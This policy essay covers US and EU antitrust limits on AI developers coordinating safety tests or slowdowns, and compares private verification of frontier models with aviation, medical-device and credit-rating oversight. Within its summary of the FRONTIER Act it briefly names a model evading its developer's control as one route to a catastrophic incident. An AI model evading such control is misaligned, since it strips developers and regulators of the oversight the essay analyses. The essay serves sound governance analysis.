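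Ordinary statutes can demand more than the Constitution does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency did not give a reasoned explanation for it. The SEC lost on this ground in *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017). The Options Clearing Corporation, a private body that guarantees trades in share options, had proposed to raise capital from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends in return. Other firms complained that the dividends were too generous, but the SEC approved the plan, largely because the corporation had hired advisers and followed a proper process.

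The federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back because the SEC had neither examined the corporation's analysis critically nor done its own. The SEC reconsidered the plan and rejected it in 2019. But a court can send a decision back only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Firms that find a safety test too strict have a reason to pay for a lawsuit, while the people whom a lenient test puts at risk may not know that the agency has approved it.

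## When does cooperation in a standards body break competition law?

The constitutional limits on delegation apply only if a private body exercises public power, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) also covers rivals who merely agree on a standard. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by comparing how an agreement harms and helps competition. A business or customer that loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

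Most product standards pass the rule of reason because they help buyers. A landlord cannot tell a safe boiler from a dangerous one by looking, so a trusted code lets careful manufacturers win business. But a manufacturer that gains influence over the code can use it against a rival.

### The boiler letter

A boiler can explode if it keeps heating after its water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore requires an automatic fuel cutoff in its boiler code, which most states have adopted as law. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these cutoffs. In the 1960s a small firm, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, which kept brief surges in the water from shutting the boiler down needlessly. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

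John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin to answer. He replied on ASME's letterhead, warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

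Hydrolevel learned of the letter in 1972 and asked for a correction. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. ASME told Hydrolevel that it had not meant to ban time delays, but customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage.

Hydrolevel sued, and the other defendants settled. ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME liable because it had given Hardin and James the authority to speak in its name. The Court reasoned that a standards body facing such liability would take more care to prevent abuse. The scheme left the code's text unchanged, so a regulator that reviewed only the text would have found nothing wrong.

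### The packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed that the code approve plastic as well as steel for conduit, the pipe that carries wires through buildings. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

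Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal to allow plastic conduit. The recruits included sales agents, employees who had nothing to do with electrical products, and an executive's wife. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and its leaders directed the voting by walkie-talkie and hand signal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, everyone else favoured it by 390 to 164. The association's board let the result stand because the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them.

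Indian Head sued Allied Tube, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. But in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to a vote in a private association whose members had money at stake. Under the ruling, steel makers could argue against plastic on its merits but could not fill the meeting with people recruited to vote against it.

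The plan was possible because anyone who paid could join and vote. Such open membership is one of the federal government's criteria for a consensus body.

### State-backed bodies and active supervision

A state may replace competition with regulation, and a private group that carries out the state's policy can share the state's immunity from antitrust law. In *North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how closely the state must supervise such a group. North Carolina's dental board was officially a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks had begun to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. The board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, and no state official reviewed the letters.

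The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state clearly intends to displace competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure behind them, and must have the power to veto or change them. It must actually make a decision, because the possibility of intervention is not enough. It also cannot be an active participant in the market.

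The active supervision test is harder to meet than the private nondelegation doctrine, under which an agency may freely accept a private body's recommendation. A rule that took effect because officials had missed a deadline would probably fail the test. The test applies to bodies that claim a state's immunity, as a consortium of AI developers might if California let it decide which models to allow on the market. A body that works under a federal agency needs a different defence.

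### Protection under federal law

Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant federal regulation to displace antitrust law, a doctrine called implied immunity. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make customers pay extra for shares in popular new companies. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit. It relied on the SEC's authority over the banks' conduct, the SEC's active use of that authority, the risk that securities and antitrust law would impose conflicting requirements, and the central place of share offerings in securities regulation. The banks were immune even though the SEC disapproved of the alleged conduct, which left the investors dependent on the SEC to enforce its own rules.

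Implied immunity from antitrust law depends partly on whether a regulator can review the private body's decision. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut off his telephone links without a hearing. The SEC could not review that decision at the time, so an antitrust suit did not interfere with the agency's work. AI developers cannot rely on implied immunity today, because no federal agency has authority over frontier model development comparable to the SEC's authority over stock exchanges.

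Congress also protected standards bodies directly in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which requires courts to judge their work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its plans owes only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit. A closed group of three developers would not qualify, because the act applies OMB's criteria for a consensus body. The act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body. They may get similar treatment for a joint research venture under an older law, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes that protection as only partial.

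Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a fuller defence against antitrust suits. The president may invite companies to make a "voluntary agreement" if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Federal officials chair the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and the government keeps a full transcript. A company that follows the approved agreement can then use the defence. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the Covid pandemic.

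An agreement among AI developers to protect power grids from AI-run attacks might qualify. Using the law for a general slowdown would be unusual, because governments have mostly invoked it to increase supplies. It would also require a president willing to find that a threat exists. Donald Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

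### Sharing test methods

Three AI developers would run little legal risk by exchanging methods for testing whether a model can break into a power company's computers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports.

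The legal risk rises if the companies also exchange test results. A developer that sees a rival's scores for an unreleased model may learn how capable the model is and when it will go on sale, and may feel less pressure to hurry its own model. An independent laboratory could keep the scores confidential and publish only the test method.

Sharing can also exclude competitors if members get something valuable that others cannot buy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its members exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument in ProMarket that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act.

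### Refusing to release models that fail a common test

A developer that decides on its own to withhold any model that fails a published test has made no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. If several developers promise one another to withhold such models, they have agreed to limit what they sell. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because a credible safety test can help buyers choose. The developers' case would be stronger if outside experts set the pass mark and any company could take the test on the same terms.

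A common test can burden small firms much more than large ones. If it costs $5 million per model, it adds 0.5 per cent to the cost of developing a $1 billion model, but 50 per cent to the cost of developing a $10 million one. The large developers could also choose a pass mark that their own next models already meet. An excluded company could rely on both *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* to argue that its rivals had misused the test.

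The legal risk is greater if members also try to keep outsiders' models off the market. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by Radiant Burners to proceed after its gas heater failed to win an industry association's seal of approval. The company claimed that the tests were arbitrary and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. An agreement by cloud companies to refuse to run untested AI models would look similar.

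### Slowing development together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development, though not to stop training models. A joint slowdown carries the most legal risk of the three kinds of cooperation. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Unlike a release test, which holds back a model because testing found a particular danger, a general slowdown also delays models that may be harmless.

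Public safety is not an easy defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The ruling is awkward for AI developers, who say that competition makes it hard for any one of them to slow down. That may be true, but it closely resembles the engineers' argument.

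The US government has challenged agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on such devices. AI developers say their agreement would delay a technology that endangers the public, whereas the carmakers' devices protected it. That difference might persuade prosecutors not to bring a case against the developers, but it would not stop customers from suing.

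On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely heavily on statements the other companies' leaders made on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman, for instance, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*.

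Publicly agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, especially when no speed limit is stated. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. These plaintiffs may look for evidence in private talks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Those talks do not prove an agreement to slow down, but they give lawyers a reason to ask what else the companies discussed.

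If a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the tripled award would be $360 million.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The companies may also jointly ask Congress to order a slowdown, since lobbying is protected. A federal agency could then set the pace.

### Do the developers need a waiver?

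The sharpest objection from a competitor came the day after Amodei's essay, in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* by Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. Gomez accepted that AI needs safety rules but called the largest developers' plans "a cartel by any other name". He compared the developers to the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave three of these agencies official status without publishing criteria by which others could earn it. Their top ratings for securities built on risky mortgages later helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

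Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, and talks about a standard are not a cartel in the legal sense. A regulator also created the barrier in his example, so enforcing antitrust law against the agencies would not have removed it. The example supports open entry and published criteria better than it supports refusing all cooperation on safety.

The developers disagree about how much legal help they need. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one if the three companies only talked about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman likewise said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before starting work. By October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would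 cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Officials have been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open to discussion. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he offered to meet any developer with a concern but said none had asked. He also said the government was considering whether to extend its cybersecurity guidance to AI threats.

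The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI in December, but it explained how prosecutors would judge a company's own controls, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

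Most of the antitrust experts who answered anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department can also review a particular plan and state in a letter whether it intends to sue. The letter would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Developers who agreed to slow down could therefore win the department's approval and still face a class action.

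Only Congress can remove that risk completely, and critics think it is dangerous to ask it to. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse. An exemption would let the companies choose a pace that suited them. If a law instead gave the decision about pace to a public agency, a private agreement would be unnecessary.

### The position in the European Union

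Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on technical development. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free to ignore it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A published AI test could meet these conditions more easily than a binding promise to withhold models.

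In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission treated the limit on technical development as a cartel even though the companies had not fixed prices. It did not object to their cooperation on some technical standards for exhaust-cleaning equipment.

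Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that brings consumers enough benefit, if the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. An agreement among all leading developers to slow down would have trouble meeting the last condition. The EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

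## Can inspection be left to private verifiers?

If an independent laboratory tested AI models, competing developers would not have to see one another's results. But someone has to choose the laboratory, pay it and notice if it becomes too lenient. Aviation has faced this problem for much longer than the AI industry has. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, and it has long let private engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturer, do much of the checking.

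### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates this work mainly because it lacks the staff. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer to act for it, and they reported to it directly. Under a system the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

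The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing's first safety assessment assumed that MCAS would move the tail stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at low speeds. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system did not. The officials who decided what pilots had to learn were also unaware of it, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By the end of that year the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's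 91 certification plans to Boeing.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Delegation does not explain all 346 deaths. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

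Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who pressure those employees can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions about a new and critical feature.

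The FAA had already taken back some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which every new aircraft needs before delivery. Boeing's employees used to issue most of them. The agency took over for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing found manufacturing defects in the 787. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, in alternate weeks.

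FAA inspectors have missed defects too. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because workers at the factory had not put back four bolts. The FAA itself had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate. An inspector who sees only the finished aircraft, whether he works for the government or a private company, cannot check for bolts behind a closed panel.

### Breast implants and credit ratings

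Outside inspectors can fail too. European law required breast implant manufacturers to hire a private certifier, called a notified body, before selling their products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them.

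TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. French officials discovered the silicone in March 2010. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

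Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank with a bundle of mortgages to sell could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

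Almost everyone misjudged American house prices, including investors with their own money at stake, as the rating agencies' defenders point out. But the agencies also had a reason not to examine deals too closely. Their customers were the banks, which could take their next deal elsewhere, rather than the pension funds that relied on the ratings.

### Who pays, who chooses, and what can the verifier see?

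In all three cases, the inspected company chose and paid the inspector. The company's choice of inspector may matter more than the payment. American public companies pay most of the PCAOB's budget but cannot replace it with a more lenient inspector.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For about half of 473 factories, the economists assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories they audited polluted less.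 The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

Nobody has made a comparable change to credit ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

A well-motivated inspector also needs the right information. TÜV Rheinland did not look at the invoices, and key FAA engineers worked from an outdated description of MCAS. Europe's 2017 law on medical devices requires certifiers to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

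Liability is the hardest of these problems to solve. An inspector who must pay for mistakes will be more careful, but may refuse the work. When Congress removed some of the credit rating agencies' legal protection in July 2010, the agencies stopped letting issuers quote their ratings in official documents. SEC rules required issuers of certain bonds to include those ratings, so the market for those bonds froze until the SEC suspended the requirement.

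### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American plan for verifying AI is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader draft on 4 June 2026. They then split the draft into separate bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and introduced this one on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the act to June instead, probably because of the earlier draft.

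A developer's duties depend on its size. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
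| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A developer has to pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used a dangerous model internally. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not respond if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

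An auditor checks each year whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes.

A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, has a harder task. It judges whether the framework is good enough, meaning whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it happens in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier could measure a model's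 hacking skills accurately and still have no agreed way to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for benefits such as faster drug discovery.

An applicant for a licence submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, decides whether the plan is adequate and whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or the models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. A verifier whose models prove unsafe can keep its licence if it reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems.

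The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who has 180 days to write them. The rules must require verifiers to disclose where their money comes from. But the developer still chooses its own verifier, as PIP did.

The verifier sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it or negotiate over a draft that Commerce has not seen. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The public gets a redacted version of the report. Commerce can write rules on when corrective action is required, but the bill itself does not require the developer to take the verifier's advice.

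Verifiers get more legal protection than TÜV Rheinland had. If a model they have assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small firm might never take the work without such protection, since one disaster could bankrupt it. But the protection leaves verifiers with little reason to be careful other than the threat of losing their licence.

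The bill also gives verifiers weaker access than its sponsors describe. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) refers to access "at any time", while the bill gives verifiers "timely access upon request". *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the bill does not provide for truly independent verification or for records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, a verifier who arrives months later may have to rely on what the developer's staff remember.

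### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers could not stop a model's release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This division would avoid most of the constitutional problems FINRA had when it tried to expel Alpine Securities.

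If the danger left no time for a hearing, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, but could not go to court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

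These powers cover only imminent catastrophes, so the Secretary could not use them if a verifier thought a model's safeguards were poor but saw no immediate danger. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's request. This protects developers better against a hasty or political order, but slows the response in an emergency.

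The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. A developer with few sales would therefore still be covered if it spent enough on research. Anthropic would itself have to follow these rules, and the coverage it proposes is broader than that of the bill in Congress.

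Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to do the testing itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The American AI Security Act, which he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

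If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, just as a FINRA rule takes effect if the SEC does nothing. The consequences could be much worse here, because a regulator can repeal a bad rule but cannot recall a model once its files are on thousands of computers. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump takes a voluntary approach instead. He asks agencies to arrange early access for up to 30 days and states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing.

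### The state laws

States have moved faster than Congress. California's governor signed two laws on AI verification in 2026. SB 813 has the state approve private verification organisations based on the plans they submit, much as the FRONTIER Act would. An early version, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence encourages developers to get certified, but it encourages them just as strongly to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

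Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of the largest developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. The sponsors' summary lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the bill's targets.

| Measure | Who sets the standard? | Who assesses? | Who licenses the assessor? | Who can stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
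|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the general test, Commerce sets minimum rules and verifiers propose methods | Private verifiers and auditors | Commerce licenses verifiers, but not the yearly auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Before House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress lists the risks, and developers write safety plans | Private evaluators | Commerce registers them | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Private draft |
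| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with the Defense Department and NSA | The NSA | Nobody, since the government does the work | The government, unless it misses its deadline | Before House committees |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers, in plans that the state approves | Private verifiers | The state | Nobody under this law | Signed |
| California AB 1405 | Other laws that require audits | Private auditors | The state registers them | Nobody under this law | Signed |
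| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer, in its own safety framework | Private auditors | Nobody | Nobody under this law | Enacted |

The federal bills are unlikely to pass in their present form. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep stricter laws. Ten days later she had not published the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

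She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico. Democrats will control both houses in January, but the president can still veto their bills.

Other proposals may compete with hers. Ted Lieu, a new member of the House Democratic leadership, wants to let the Homeland Security Department order AI systems to slow or shut down, and is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

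### Would a market for verifiers work?

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers goes back to a 2019 paper on "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum risk of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of them. These regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government concentrates on checking their results.

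Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough. A private regulator can pay higher salaries and change a test in a week. Competition also gives the government a replacement if one firm performs badly. The health department had no replacement for UNOS during the decades it ran the transplant network.

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Such accountability is easier to arrange for common accidents than for rare catastrophes. A government can compare the crash rates of cars that two firms have certified, but it would have no such record of AI disasters.

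Verifiers may also lack reliable tests. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know are notoriously hard to design. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, worried about conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

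Another objection is that very few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them work for AI developers or hope to. Europe had a similar shortage after the PIP scandal. Its 2017 law made notified bodies apply for approval again under stricter rules. When the law took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 had been approved, compared with more than 50 under the old law. This shortage made manufacturers wait so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU postponed the law's deadlines, to 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others.

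The FRONTIER Act would handle a shortage differently. Developers would not need a verifier's approval to release a model, so a shortage of verifiers would not delay products. No very large developer would have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one firm did, several developers might have to share it, and the department would find it hard to revoke its licence. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are, what keeps others out and how independent they are, which would give Congress some warning of a shortage but would not increase the number of trained assessors.

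A lack of clients could be as harmful as a lack of verifiers. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $20 million a year, and one of them will move to a competitor if it gets a bad report. If the verifier is honest, it keeps $20 million. If it is lenient, it keeps $40 million unless the Commerce Department finds out and revokes its licence, which leaves it with nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the department finds out. On average, leniency then earns, in millions of dollars:

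40 × (1 − *p*)

This is less than 20 only if *p* is more than one half, so the department would have to catch lenient verifiers more than half the time. If the verifier had twenty such clients, it would earn $380 million by being honest and $400 million × (1 − *p*) by being lenient. A chance of detection just above 5 per cent would then be enough to make honesty more profitable. Large accounting firms have thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but few AI developers are big enough to need a licensed verifier.

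Verifiers may care about their reputations or their work as well as their fees, and a developer that dropped one after a bad report would attract attention. Still, the department could remove most of the temptation to go easy on developers by assigning verifiers for fixed terms, as the economists did in Gujarat. Developers would object that a verifier they hadn't chosen might not understand their systems or keep their secrets. The department could partly answer both objections by letting a developer reject one or two names from a list.

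Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote also warns that verification could become a "regulatory moat", protecting large developers from smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers reduce that danger, because only the largest companies would have to pay for a verifier.

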